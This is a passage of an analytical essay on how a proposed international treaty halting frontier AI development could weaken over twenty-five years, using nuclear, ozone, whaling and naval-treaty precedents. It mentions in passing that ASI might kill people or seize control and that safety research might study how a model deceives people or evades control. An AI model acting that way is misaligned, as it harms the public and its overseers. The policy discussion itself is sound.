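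The narrow result did not end the argument. The owners kept the plant ready for years, and in 1980 supporters of nuclear power gathered more than 400,000 signatures for lifting the ban. The owners gave up on the plant only after a last attempt to lift the ban failed in parliament in March 1985. The Chernobyl accident a year later removed most of the remaining support for nuclear power.

Austria put the ban into its constitution only in 1999, when hardly anyone still wanted to lift it. Lifting it now requires a two-thirds vote in the main chamber of parliament. The ban had survived its hardest years before 1999, so constitutional protection cannot explain why it survived them. As with Nyarko's treaties, a strong legal form may partly be a sign that a commitment was already secure.

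### Palau's constitutional clause

Palau, a group of Pacific islands then under American administration, started with the strongest law of the three. Its constitution, which voters approved in 1979, barred nuclear weapons unless three-quarters of those voting in a referendum agreed to admit them. But the United States wanted its nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships to be allowed through. It offered Palau independence and several hundred million dollars in aid under a compact that allowed this.

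Palauans voted on the compact seven times between 1983 and 1990. Each time it won between 61% and 73% of the vote, which was below the threshold for approval. In 1987 the government held a separate vote to lower that threshold and declared the compact approved, but Palau's courts rejected the procedure.

The clause had a weakness, because amending the constitution took only a majority nationwide and a majority in three-quarters of Palau's states, rather than three-quarters of all voters. In November 1992, 62% voted to let a simple majority approve the compact. A year later the compact passed with 68%, less than it had received in 1987. The nuclear clause is still in the constitution, but American ships may now visit without disclosing whether they carry nuclear weapons.

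The clause delayed the compact for a decade, against a far more powerful country. But its opponents needed to win only one vote, and they could keep trying until they did. Supporters of a halt would face the same problem, and should at least make the rule for changing the protection as strict as the protection itself.

### Putting a halt into American law

Congress could pass a licensing law that banned training above the treaty's limits without a permit. The law would stay in force even if a president left the treaty, because leaving a treaty does not repeal related statutes. The president would then need Congress to make large training runs legal again.

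A president could also decline to enforce the law. A 2024 statute banned the video app TikTok from January 2025 unless its Chinese owner sold it. Trump told officials not to enforce the ban and repeatedly extended that instruction until investors completed a deal a year later.

Criminal penalties would make it riskier for companies to rely on a president who tolerated violations. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring federal charges, which is longer than a presidential term, so an executive could face prosecution under the next president. The outgoing president could issue pardons, but these would not cover crimes under state law. Such penalties would do little to stop a secret government project. Congress could forbid spending on one, though Reagan administration officials evaded a similar ban in the 1980s by funding Nicaraguan rebels with money from secret arms sales to Iran.

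A standing agency would employ people who knew how to run the halt and had reason to defend it. But an agency depends on the current government for its leaders and much of its money. In 2025 Trump's officials canceled most programs of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, within two months and closed it by July, although Congress had established it by statute and had not voted to abolish it. A halt agency would be harder to neutralize this way if the licensing law banned large training runs without a permit, because closing the agency would leave nobody able to issue permits.

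Removing chips and factories would restrain even a president who ignored the law. Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding would take a decade or more, which is longer than two presidential terms, so a president who ordered it would probably leave office before it finished. American law could not achieve this alone, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the most advanced machines for printing them. A country that dismantled its chips first would also have to trust its rivals to follow.

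### The objection to binding successors

Thomas Jefferson gave the classic democratic objection in a 1789 letter to James Madison. He argued that the earth belongs to the living, so no generation may bind the next. He calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead within about nineteen years, and concluded that every law and constitution should expire by then. People live longer now, so the same calculation would give over thirty years for American adults. A halt of twenty-five years might therefore pass Jefferson's test, though many voters in its later years would have had no say in adopting it.

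Madison replied that some acts of one generation benefit the next, and that people tacitly consent to a law when they could repeal it and choose not to. His reply works well for a statute. It is weaker for a constitutional clause that most voters want to repeal and cannot, and weaker still for factories that no longer exist, since repealing a law would not bring them back. The measures that would best protect a halt are therefore also the hardest to reconcile with majority rule.

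Supporters of a halt also argue that building ASI could bind later generations far more tightly than any law. If ASI killed people or took control from them, no election could reverse that, whereas a later government could always end a halt. This argument is strong for someone who thinks the danger is serious, but someone who expects ASI to be safe and to cure diseases can reply that the loss is also irreversible for people who die waiting for those cures.

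The argument also makes a stronger case for slowing a decision to leave than for preventing one. Sweden's parliament must pass a constitutional amendment twice, with an election in between. Suppose a party opposed to the halt had to win two presidential elections in a row to leave it, and had an even chance in each. The halt would have a 33% chance of surviving six elections, compared with 1.6% if one win were enough, and voters who really wanted to leave could still do so. An ordinary American statute could not guarantee this delay, because a later Congress could repeal it with a single vote. A treaty requiring more than four years' notice of withdrawal would come closer, if presidents respected the notice period.

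## States outside the halt and rising powers

American and Chinese laws cannot restrain a state that never joins a halt. A state that does join may later grow much stronger and decide that it agreed to terms that gave it too little. Over twenty-five years, a halt would probably face both problems.

### How soon an outsider could catch up

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Finke cites an American lead over China of about seven months.

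These estimates are for matching the current frontier, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how much longer ASI would take. Catching up could also take longer than they expect, because developers who are behind learn a lot by copying the leaders, who would no longer be producing anything new to copy. But outsiders could build on existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released many of them for anyone to download.

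A halt also keeps the leaders where they are. A country that is ten years behind today would normally still be behind in 2037, but under a halt it could catch up with the leaders and then overtake them. The number of states that must hold back for the halt to work would therefore tend to grow. If that number rose from two to five after the first ten years, and each state had the 1% annual chance of leaving used earlier, the chance that all of them stayed for twenty-five years would be 38%, compared with 60% if the number remained at two.

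### Who could come next

South Korea may be the country best placed to develop frontier AI outside a halt. Samsung and SK Hynix are two of the three main makers of the specialized memory that AI chips need, and Samsung also manufactures advanced processors. In October 2025 Nvidia announced it would supply more than 260,000 AI chips to the South Korean government and Korean companies.

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money and energy, and can hire researchers from abroad. In November 2025 the United States allowed a state-backed company in each country to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. France has Mistral, one of the few companies outside the United States and China that trains large general-purpose models. France also exported enough electricity in 2024, net of imports, to power ten one-gigawatt data centers all year.

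Few countries would lack the electricity to run a large cluster of AI chips. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need around 70 megawatts. Even with cooling and other equipment, the total is well within the output of one ordinary power station.

A frontier project also needs few people. Scher and colleagues count 199 authors on the paper for DeepSeek-V3 and 168 on the paper for Kimi K2, both leading Chinese models of their time. A halt would put many such specialists out of work, and a state outside it could recruit them. To prevent this, member states could pay them to do other work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and other governments set up a center that gave former weapons scientists peaceful work.

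India has many engineers and a large economy, but no factory that makes advanced AI chips. Russia has energy and strong mathematicians, but sanctions limit the chips it can buy. So for now, most of the states best able to continue developing frontier AI are American allies or partners, which would find it hard to refuse if Washington insisted they stop. Over twenty-five years, some could become less dependent on the United States, and others could acquire the chips they lack.

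### India, Pakistan and Israel outside the NPT

The NPT recognizes only the five countries that tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers. India refused to join on those terms, which would have let China keep its weapons while denying them to India. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb two years later. In 1974 India tested a device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Pakistan, which had lost a war to India in 1971, started its own program the next year. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

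Israel probably had a usable nuclear weapon before the NPT opened for signature in 1968. In 1969 President Nixon privately agreed to tolerate it as long as Israel kept quiet about it. SIPRI estimated that in 2025 India had about 180 warheads, Pakistan about 170 and Israel about 90.

Outside pressure on these countries depended on what else the great powers wanted. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its nuclear program, restored it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and cut it off again in 1990, after Soviet troops had left. In 2001 it lifted sanctions because it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main restriction in 2008.

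The NPT survived having nuclear-armed states outside it because most members did not feel they needed a bomb in response. An AI halt might not survive even one such outsider, if MIRI is right about ASI. An outsider can also equip other states, as when the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

### How the Montreal Protocol brought everyone in

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it.

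Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to stop buying CFCs from countries that stayed out, then to stop selling CFCs to them, and to restrict imports of products containing the chemicals. A country that exported refrigerators could therefore lose customers by not joining. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these trade limits were essential to winning full participation. The threat grew as more countries joined, because outsiders had fewer countries left to trade with.

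Poorer countries also received help. They had ten extra years to meet the limits, and in 1990 the members created a fund to cover their added costs. It had $160 million for its first three years, with another $80 million available if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Substitutes made the CFC phase-out affordable. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and it expected to sell the replacements. A new refrigerant only had to keep food cold. Frontier AI would be harder to replace, because a government that wants ASI for military superiority would not get that superiority from the AI systems it could still use.

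The ozone treaty was also easier to check than an AI halt would be, because banned gases drift across borders, while a secret training run releases nothing that foreign scientists could collect from the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later used measurements from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal production, and emissions fell.

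### Trade limits and benefits in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft uses trade in a similar way. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to a non-party. They would also need permission to sell it other advanced chips, which the draft defines broadly enough to include those in most phones and computers. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could also stop non-parties from renting AI chips remotely or using AI models online. Staying out could therefore harm a country's whole economy.

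A country that joined could own and produce AI chips under supervision. Scher and colleagues also list security, access to AI infrastructure and pooled resources as possible benefits, but their draft includes no fund like the Montreal Protocol's. Such a fund could be useful for countries that have few chips to lose but could still host someone else's project.

The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* doubts that chip controls can stop anyone. Within a year of Washington restricting sales to China, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was producing advanced 7-nanometer chips for a Huawei phone. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because SMIC had already made simpler 7-nanometer chips before the controls and could still buy some of the Dutch machines it needed. Also, if China joined a halt, the country with the most experience of getting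 around chip controls would help enforce them.

Smuggling is a more serious problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025. A small fraction of these would be enough to exceed the draft's training ceiling. Chips wear out, so a state outside the halt would need a continuing supply or its own factories. But the halt would stop members from designing better chips, so the outsider's old ones would not become obsolete.

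### Sabotage and force as a last resort

If a non-party tried to build ASI, any member could take "protective actions" against it, from sabotage to military strikes, just as it could against a state leaving the halt. Except in an emergency, the member should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would have to announce its targets and what would make it stop, and it could not annex territory. The Executive Council would review the action afterward. The promise not to retaliate would bind other members but not the country under attack.

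Supporters hope that the threat would make attacks unnecessary. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a government that understood the danger would have no reason to build ASI, because it would die too. A government that saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone might be reckless enough to try, but it would probably hold back if the major powers made clear that they would treat the project as a threat to their own survival. The page accepts that enforcement could require military force, or even war.

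The payoffs used earlier for a tempted government give a rough idea of how credible the threat of a strike would have to be. Building ASI at a 5% risk of disaster is worth 14 to that government, and restraint is worth 3. If a strike that stopped the project would leave the government at −10, it should hold back when it thinks the chance of such a strike is at least 46%. If the government would lose only the project, leaving it at 0, the chance would have to be at least 79%.

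High odds of detection are hard to achieve in a country that admits no inspectors. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centers with around 10,000 H100 chips, but are unsure about those with 1,000. A government that does not believe frontier AI is dangerous might also doubt that foreign leaders fear it enough to risk a war.

Escalation is the main objection to using force. Some strikes have ended a project. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt it. But after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger, secret program to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The book's website cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcement. Afterward, Iran kept inspectors away from the bombed sites, and the inspectors could no longer account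 for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Less than a year after the strike, the United States was at war with Iran.

None of those countries had nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan, Israel, France, Britain and Russia have them, and bombing a data center in any of them could start a nuclear war. Yudkowsky and Soares might still prefer that risk to letting the project finish, since they expect ASI to kill everyone. A president who put the danger of ASI at 5% might decide against bombing, and the country outside the halt would know that.

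The legal basis for a strike would be disputed too. The draft relies on the right of self-defense in the UN Charter, but the Charter recognizes that right "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments reject its use against a danger that is still developing. Members of a halt could agree that such strikes were lawful, but a treaty cannot take away a non-party's rights without its consent. The Security Council could authorize force, but any of its five permanent members could veto it.

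### How far power can shift in twenty-five years

The balance of power that negotiators start with may not last as long as the halt. In *The World in Purchasing Power Parity* (2026), Sanyal, Arora and Sharma use IMF data to calculate countries' shares of world output, adjusted for differences in prices:

| Country | Share in 2000 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 6.7% | 19.6% |
| United States | 20.4% | 14.6% |
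| India | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Russia | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Japan | 6.8% | 3.3% |
| Germany | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| Indonesia | 1.7% | 2.4% |

A council of the two largest economies set up in 2000 would have consisted of the United States and Japan. By 2025 Japan had fallen to fifth place and India had risen from fifth to third.

The United States still has the larger economy at market exchange rates. S&P Global (2022) put China's share of world output at 3.6% in 2000 and 18.6% in 2021, when the US share was 24.1%. The World Bank's *ICP 2021* explains that market rates inflate the share of countries where prices are high. But market rates are the better guide to how many imported chips a country can afford, while figures adjusted for price differences are better for judging what it can build at home. China's economy at market rates has since slipped from about three-quarters the size of America's in 2021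 to less than two-thirds in 2025, so a rise can partly reverse.

Forecasts of China's and America's shares of global GDP disagree. Outlook Business' *India to surpass China in share of global GDP by 2060* reports that the World Inequality Lab, a research group in Paris, projects China's share will be twice America's by 2035. That looks too fast. The IMF forecasts in Sanyal and colleagues' paper give China 20.4% and the United States 13.9% in 2030. To reach that ratio by 2035, China's economy would then have to grow more than six percentage points a year faster than America's. Negotiators could not safely assume any particular ranking of economies for 2050.

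Changes this large matter for how long a halt would last, because in the alliance data described earlier, violations were much more likely when power shifted. That study measured power differently, but the American share of output fell by more than a quarter in these twenty-five years, and China's nearly tripled.

### Japan and the naval ratio

At the Washington conference of 1921–22, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their battleship fleets in a ratio of 5:5:3. Many Japanese officers had wanted 70% of the American tonnage, which they thought they needed to defeat an American fleet that crossed the Pacific. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60% because he knew Japan could not win a shipbuilding race against a much richer country. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific.

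The bargain looked worse to Japan as the years passed. In 1931 a former American codebreaker, Herbert Yardley, revealed that the United States had read Japan's telegrams during the conference and known how much its delegates could concede, in a book that sold well in Japan. By then a second treaty had extended the limits to smaller warships, and a nationalist had shot the Japanese prime minister who pushed it through. By 1934 the Japanese navy had forced out many of the senior officers who supported the limits.

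In October 1934, Japan asked for the same upper limit on its navy as Britain and the United States, and they refused. On 29 December, Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty, which expired two years later.

A rising power can reject a bargain that still works in its favor, as Japan did with the naval treaty. Japan's ratio was generous for the size of its economy. That economy had grown during the Depression while America's shrank, but in 1934 it was still less than a quarter the size. Without limits the United States could build far more ships, and during the Second World War it did. But the treaty's opponents in Japan wanted equal status and freedom to act in Asia, so it did not help much that the limits also held back a stronger rival.

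The MIRI draft has no such ratio, because the same training ceiling applies to everyone. Countries would instead be unequal in their access to chips. In a 2025 dataset from the research group Epoch AI, the United States had about 75% of the computing power of known AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The Executive Council could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, and would have to approve every transfer of chipmaking equipment between members. India would therefore need American and Chinese permission to import the equipment for an AI chip industry.

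Members could agree from the start to adjust each country's allowance by a formula. If allowances had followed shares of world output, adjusted for price differences between countries, India's would have doubled between 2000 and 2025 without a new negotiation. But America's would have shrunk by more than a quarter, and a president might object to that as strongly as Japan's admirals objected to a naval limit set at 60% of America's.

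### A council of two

Under the draft, the United States and China could together amend the treaty for all members. Other members could recommend amendments, and the Council could invite some of them to its discussions, but they would have no vote. Even a mid-sized training run in Brazil would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. But a surprise inspection inside China or the United States would require that country's consent, because the Council acts only by consensus.

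In 1998 Jaswant Singh, soon to become India's foreign minister, called the nuclear order under the NPT "nuclear apartheid", and the same complaint would apply to an AI halt. Resentment might not make countries leave at once, but it could make them slow to report smuggling or join sanctions. The two leaders could not easily do without their cooperation. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan supply machines, memory and materials that chipmakers need, and any of them could weaken the controls by selling to an outsider.

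Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, would be an especially difficult case. Scher and colleagues suggest following the arrangement used for the NPT. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by it, and it accepts international inspections through an agreement with the United States. However, the MIRI draft would give China a veto over the inspectorate, and many Taiwanese would see Chinese officials in their chip factories as a step toward Chinese rule.

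The Council could admit more members, but each would gain a veto. If every member independently had a 90% chance of accepting a necessary change to the rules, two members would agree 81% of the time and six only 53%. Majority voting would avoid this, but the United States and China would have to accept that other countries could outvote them. The Australian Institute of International Affairs article suggests a smaller role for middle powers such as Australia, which could draft standards that rivals would not propose to each other. That might make the rules look less like a deal between two countries, though it would still leave India without a vote.

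## Reinterpretation and exemptions

Suppose every capable state joined a halt and none ever left. The halt could still fail, because members could start to claim that its rules allowed more than they used to. The treaty would then survive formally but not effectively. Earlier agreements have loosened in at least four ways:

| How the restraint weakens | Case |
|---|---|
| A government reads old words in a new way | ABM Treaty, 1985 |
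| A permitted purpose grows | Whaling for research, from 1987 |
| Members grant one favored state a waiver | Nuclear trade with India, 2008 |
| A limit loosens step by step | Missile export rules for drones, from 2020 |

### The broad reading of the ABM Treaty

In March 1983 Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program on defenses that might make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Some of the proposed defenses involved lasers or particle beams in space. The ABM Treaty was an obstacle because the United States and the Soviet Union had understood it to allow tests of such technologies only in fixed systems on land.

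On 6 October 1985, Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, offered a "broad" reading of the ABM Treaty on television. This reading allowed the United States to develop and test space-based and mobile defenses that used new physical principles, but not to deploy them. According to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists, Reagan decided five days later that the broad reading was fully justified, but that the Strategic Defense Initiative would keep to the narrow one as a matter of policy.

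Tests mattered because a country with a proven system might build it nationwide quickly, and perhaps secretly. Biden and Ritch explain in *The Treaty Power* that the treaty's ban therefore applied at an earlier stage. The MIRI draft bans large training runs for a similar reason.

Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, supplied the argument for the broad reading. He claimed that secret negotiating records showed the Soviet Union had never agreed to a ban on testing the new technologies, and that officials' testimony to the Senate in 1972 supported him. When senators showed that the testimony did not support him, he blamed young lawyers on his staff and argued instead that a president could disregard much of what earlier officials had told the Senate. This account comes from Joe Biden, then a senator leading the opposition, and John Ritch, who worked for the Senate Foreign Relations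 Committee, and they were not neutral.

Supporters also made a practical case. The Heritage Foundation complained in *Weighing the Evidence* that the narrow reading was stopping scientists from building on early breakthroughs. The White House warned in a *Statement of Administration Policy* that writing the narrow reading into law would weaken American negotiators at a sensitive time.

Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat who was generally friendly to the military, obtained the negotiating records and published a detailed rebuttal in 1987. He and Senator Carl Levin then added a provision to the defense bill that barred tests outside the narrow reading unless Congress approved them. Republicans held up the bill for four months. On 17 September the Senate voted 58 to 38 to keep the restriction, despite a veto threat, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Senate Votes to Limit Testing of ‘Star Wars’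 System*. A version of the restriction became law, and Congress limited the tests again for the next fiscal year.

In May 1988 the Senate attached what became known as the Biden Condition to its approval of the INF Treaty. The condition required presidents to interpret the treaty as the president and the Senate had understood it at the time. To adopt a different reading, a president would need either a new law or the Senate's consent to a new treaty or protocol.

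The Clinton administration formally abandoned the broad reading in July 1993. In a fact sheet, *Presidential Decisions on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and Theater Ballistic Missile Defenses*, it also withdrew earlier American proposals to allow five or six defensive sites and hundreds more interceptors. The treaty's limits had survived, though a later president withdrew the United States from the treaty.

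Congress was able to defend the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty because it knew about SDI and funded it. But legislators might not learn for years that an AI halt had been reinterpreted, because an official could decide in a classified memo that a military project did not count as frontier research.

### Japan's scientific whaling

The 1946 whaling convention lets any member issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". It also requires permit holders to process the whales they catch, so selling the meat is legal. These rules mattered little while commercial whaling was allowed. In the 31 years before a moratorium on commercial whaling took effect in the mid-1980s, Japan killed 840 whales for research.

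Japan accepted the moratorium under American pressure. In 1987, as its commercial hunt in the Antarctic ended, it started a research program there. The program killed about 6,700 minke whales over eighteen seasons. Its successor, which began in 2005, raised the annual target for minke whales to about 850 and added fin and humpback whales.

Australia sued, and in March 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled against Japan by twelve votes to four in *Whaling in the Antarctic*. The court accepted that the program involved scientific research, but found that its design and scale were not reasonable for its stated aims. Japan had paid too little attention to methods that did not kill whales, and could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, based on nine whales.

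Japan canceled the next season's hunt, then returned in late 2015 with a new program and a target of 333 minke whales. It had also excluded disputes over marine life from its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. In September 2018 the whaling commission voted 41 to 27 against a Japanese proposal to allow commercial whaling again. Japan left the convention on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day.

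Japan stayed in the whaling convention for about thirty years while using its research exemption to keep hunting. The enlarged program ran for almost a decade before the International Court of Justice ordered Japan to stop it, partly because Australia did not sue until 2010. If a laboratory misused a research exemption under an AI halt for that long, a ruling would probably come too late.

Japan's exit did less harm to whales than one might expect. Japan stopped hunting in the Antarctic, and its quota for 2020 was 383 whales, compared with about 640 in its last year of research whaling. But few Japanese people still ate much whale meat, and demand for better AI would not fade in the same way.

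### India's nuclear waiver

After India's 1974 nuclear test, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992 its members agreed not to sell reactors or nuclear fuel to any country other than the NPT's recognized nuclear powers unless it opened all its nuclear facilities to inspection, which India refused to do.

George W. Bush wanted India as a partner in Asia, and in 2005 he offered to restore nuclear trade. India promised to separate its civilian and military facilities and place 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had to agree by consensus to waive its export rules for India, and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members that resisted. After heavy American lobbying and an Indian statement reaffirming its voluntary moratorium on testing, all 45 members agreed to the waiver on 6 September 2008.

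Supporters could say that the waiver brought more of India's nuclear industry under inspection, and India has not tested a weapon since. Critics argued that imported uranium would free India's own supply for bombs. By SIPRI's estimates, India's arsenal more than doubled between 2008 and 2025. But India was expanding its arsenal anyway, so nobody can say how much of the increase the waiver caused.

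Pakistan asked for a deal like India's and did not get one. Since 2009 it has blocked talks on a treaty to stop producing material for bombs, and has cited the Indian deal among its reasons. China agreed to sell Pakistan two more reactors and claimed that an older contract covered them, which the United States disputed.

Members of an AI halt could face the same choice if India or another important country stayed outside. They might persuade it to join by leaving some of its chips uninspected, and the bargain might reduce the danger at first. But if the United States obtained such terms for a partner, China would have a strong case for seeking the same terms for one of its own partners.

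### Drones under missile rules

The 35 members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement created in 1987, agree to a strong presumption against exporting missiles or drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers. The rule was meant mainly for missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, but it also covered large American drones such as the Reaper.

China is not a member, and it sold armed drones to several countries that the United States had turned down. Washington asked the other members to relax the rule for slower drones but could not get a consensus. On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would act alone and treat large drones with a top speed below 800 kilometers an hour as if they belonged to a less restricted category.

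Joe Biden kept that policy, and in January 2025 he gave officials more discretion to approve exports of missiles and large drones to trusted partners. In September 2025 Trump's State Department went further and said it would review exports of advanced drones much as it reviews exports of crewed aircraft. This made it easier to sell Reapers to countries such as Saudi Arabia.

These changes combined reinterpretation with gradual relaxation. The written limit remained 500 kilograms and 300 kilometers, but within about five years the United States had largely stopped applying it to drones. Each step was defensible, since a Reaper is more like a slow aircraft than a ballistic missile. The pressure came from a country outside the regime, as it had when the United States left the INF Treaty, but this time the United States could respond without withdrawing.

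### Who can loosen the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft allows its rules to change because AI may change. The table gives the main procedures:

| Change | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Amendment to the main text | The Executive Council, by consensus |
| Training limits and technical definitions | The technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto |
| Urgent change to some limits | The technical body's director-general for 30 days, then the Council |
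| Exemption for a particular activity | The technical body, if the director-general considers it safe, subject to the same veto |

Amendments to the text need active agreement, but it is less clear whether other changes do. Under one article, the technical body proposes changes to definitions, while under others it can make those changes itself, subject to a veto. If silence counts as consent, a new exemption would stand until someone objected. An emergency restriction, by contrast, would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The procedure could therefore make it easier to loosen the rules than to tighten them. Negotiators could fix this by requiring both governments to approve any change that loosens the rules.

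The veto protects the limits only as long as either the United States or China wants to keep them, so it would not prevent an exemption that both want, or exemptions that each accepts for the other. Other members could complain at the conference held every three years, but they could not block the change.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a different version on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, spreads this power more widely. A fifteen-member council could raise the training limit by majority vote but would need a two-thirds vote to grant an exemption. Two governments could no longer loosen the rules by themselves, but neither of them could block a higher limit alone.

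Some words in the MIRI draft could also be reinterpreted. It restricts research that would "significantly" increase the capabilities of general-purpose systems or "dramatically" reduce the computation they need. A laboratory could claim that each of ten improvements was too small to count, even if their combined effect was dramatic. The version on the book's website omits these qualifiers and covers any improvement to frontier methods that makes AI more capable or efficient. That wording is clearer but would restrict more harmless research.

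The draft defines ASI as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, so a government could claim that it was trying to build something less capable. To close this loophole, the draft presumes that unauthorized work beyond the training limits is meant to create ASI.

### Exemptions most likely to grow

Military data centers would be a likely source of pressure. The draft allows lighter physical access and more automated checks at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues still want verification there, but concede that different rules for different facilities might look unfair. A government with a lightly inspected site would have a reason to move more work there, and its rival would have a reason to ask for the same terms, so the exemption could grow even if no one proposed training a larger model.

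Medical exemptions would attract more public sympathy. The draft encourages research on specific applications such as diagnosis and drug discovery, and the technical body could let a medical project exceed 10^24 FLOP. A model that predicts how proteins fold is easy to distinguish from a general assistant. But a system that reads the medical literature, plans experiments and writes software to analyze the results would need many of the abilities the halt is meant to limit. Its developers could sincerely call it a medical tool, and an official who refused to exempt it might have to explain the decision to patients with no other treatment.

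Safety research could be the hardest exemption to police, because the halt can't end without it. The draft allows exemptions for safety evaluations, and researchers may have good reasons to study a more capable model than the rules normally permit, such as learning how it deceives people or whether a method of control still works. But training the model would also teach them how to build it. Companies with idle chips and engineers would have an incentive to describe ordinary development as safety research, just as Japan's whalers had an incentive to describe their hunting as scientific research.

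Inspectors could apply the court's test from the whaling case by asking whether a smaller model would answer the research question and whether the size of the training run was reasonable for the experiment. They could also stop the developers from selling the model afterward, which would remove much of the reason to exaggerate its scientific value. These measures would not help if a government wanted the model itself.

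### A cap that rises 30% a year

The training limit could also rise without any exemption. Suppose the technical body starts at 10^24 FLOP and raises the cap by 30% a year, perhaps because cheaper chips and years without an accident make the old limit look too strict. After *t* years the cap is

10^24 × 1.3^t

which comes to about 7 × 10^26 after twenty-five years. For comparison, the largest estimate that Epoch AI had published for any training run by September 2025 was about 5 × 10^26. The cap would pass that level in its twenty-fourth year.

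The cap could rise 700-fold without anyone proposing an increase that large. If it were raised at the reviews held every three years, each increase would be by a factor of about 2.2, and eight of them would bring the cap to about 5.4 × 10^26.

The cap also understates what developers could build if algorithms improved. The table adds the modest rate used earlier for research that slips past the ban, with the computation needed for a given capability falling by a factor of 1.1 each year:

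| Years into the halt | Cap in FLOP | Equivalent with algorithms from the start of the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 10 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 20 | 1.9 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| 25 | 7.1 × 10^26 | 7.6 × 10^27 |

With this progress, developers would pass the equivalent of the 2025 estimate after about seventeen years. An unchanged cap would loosen the restriction over time, so the technical body would have to lower the cap to about 9 × 10^22 to keep permitted capability constant for twenty-five years.

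A critic of MIRI could fairly reply that even the rising cap would be a remarkable slowdown. Companies in about 2050 could use roughly as much computation as one of them had already used to train a model by 2025, and that model did not cause a global catastrophe. The danger is that the cap would keep rising. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous. An official who opposed the next 30% increase would therefore have no clear evidence that it was worse than the last one.

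### Whether flexibility prevents collapse

The best argument for allowing such changes is that a rigid halt might end sooner. The ABM Treaty ended after its members failed to agree on an update. Japan left the whaling convention after a court restricted its exemption and other members refused to reopen commercial whaling. A government that can get a limited exemption has less reason to leave an agreement, and it is still bound by the remaining rules.

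For a rough comparison, suppose a rigid halt has a 3.3% annual risk of ending, as estimated from the ABM and INF treaties, and a flexible one has a 1% risk. Their chances of lasting twenty-five years are then 44% and 78%. But the flexible halt might also be loosened enough to permit ASI. If the chance of that is above about 44%, the flexible halt is less likely than the rigid one to prevent ASI for the full period, although it is much more likely to remain in force.

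Flexible rules can be tightened as well as loosened. The Montreal Protocol allows a two-thirds majority, including most developing members and most other members, to speed up the phase-out of chemicals it already controls. These changes bind every member without a new ratification, and members have used the procedure several times. The MIRI draft could be tightened in a similar way, although the American and Chinese vetoes would make this harder.

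Exemptions can shrink too. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries had to stop using the pesticide methyl bromide in most farming by 2005, except for "critical uses". Applicants had to show they had no workable substitute and were trying to find one. Experts reviewed the requests, and member countries approved amounts for particular years. The American exemption fell from more than 9,000 tonnes for 2005 to about 235 tonnes for 2016. Better substitutes made this possible, but the procedure also made farmers keep justifying their use. Japan, by contrast, issued its own whaling permits and decided how many whales to include.

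An AI halt could follow the methyl bromide rules by giving each exemption for medical or safety research an end date and an independent review. Military exemptions would be harder to handle this way because governments would resist showing reviewers the evidence. Officials could require proof that an increase in the training cap was safe before approving it, but nobody yet knows what would count as proof. Until someone did, the cap could not rise, and the halt would lose some of the flexibility meant to keep members from leaving.
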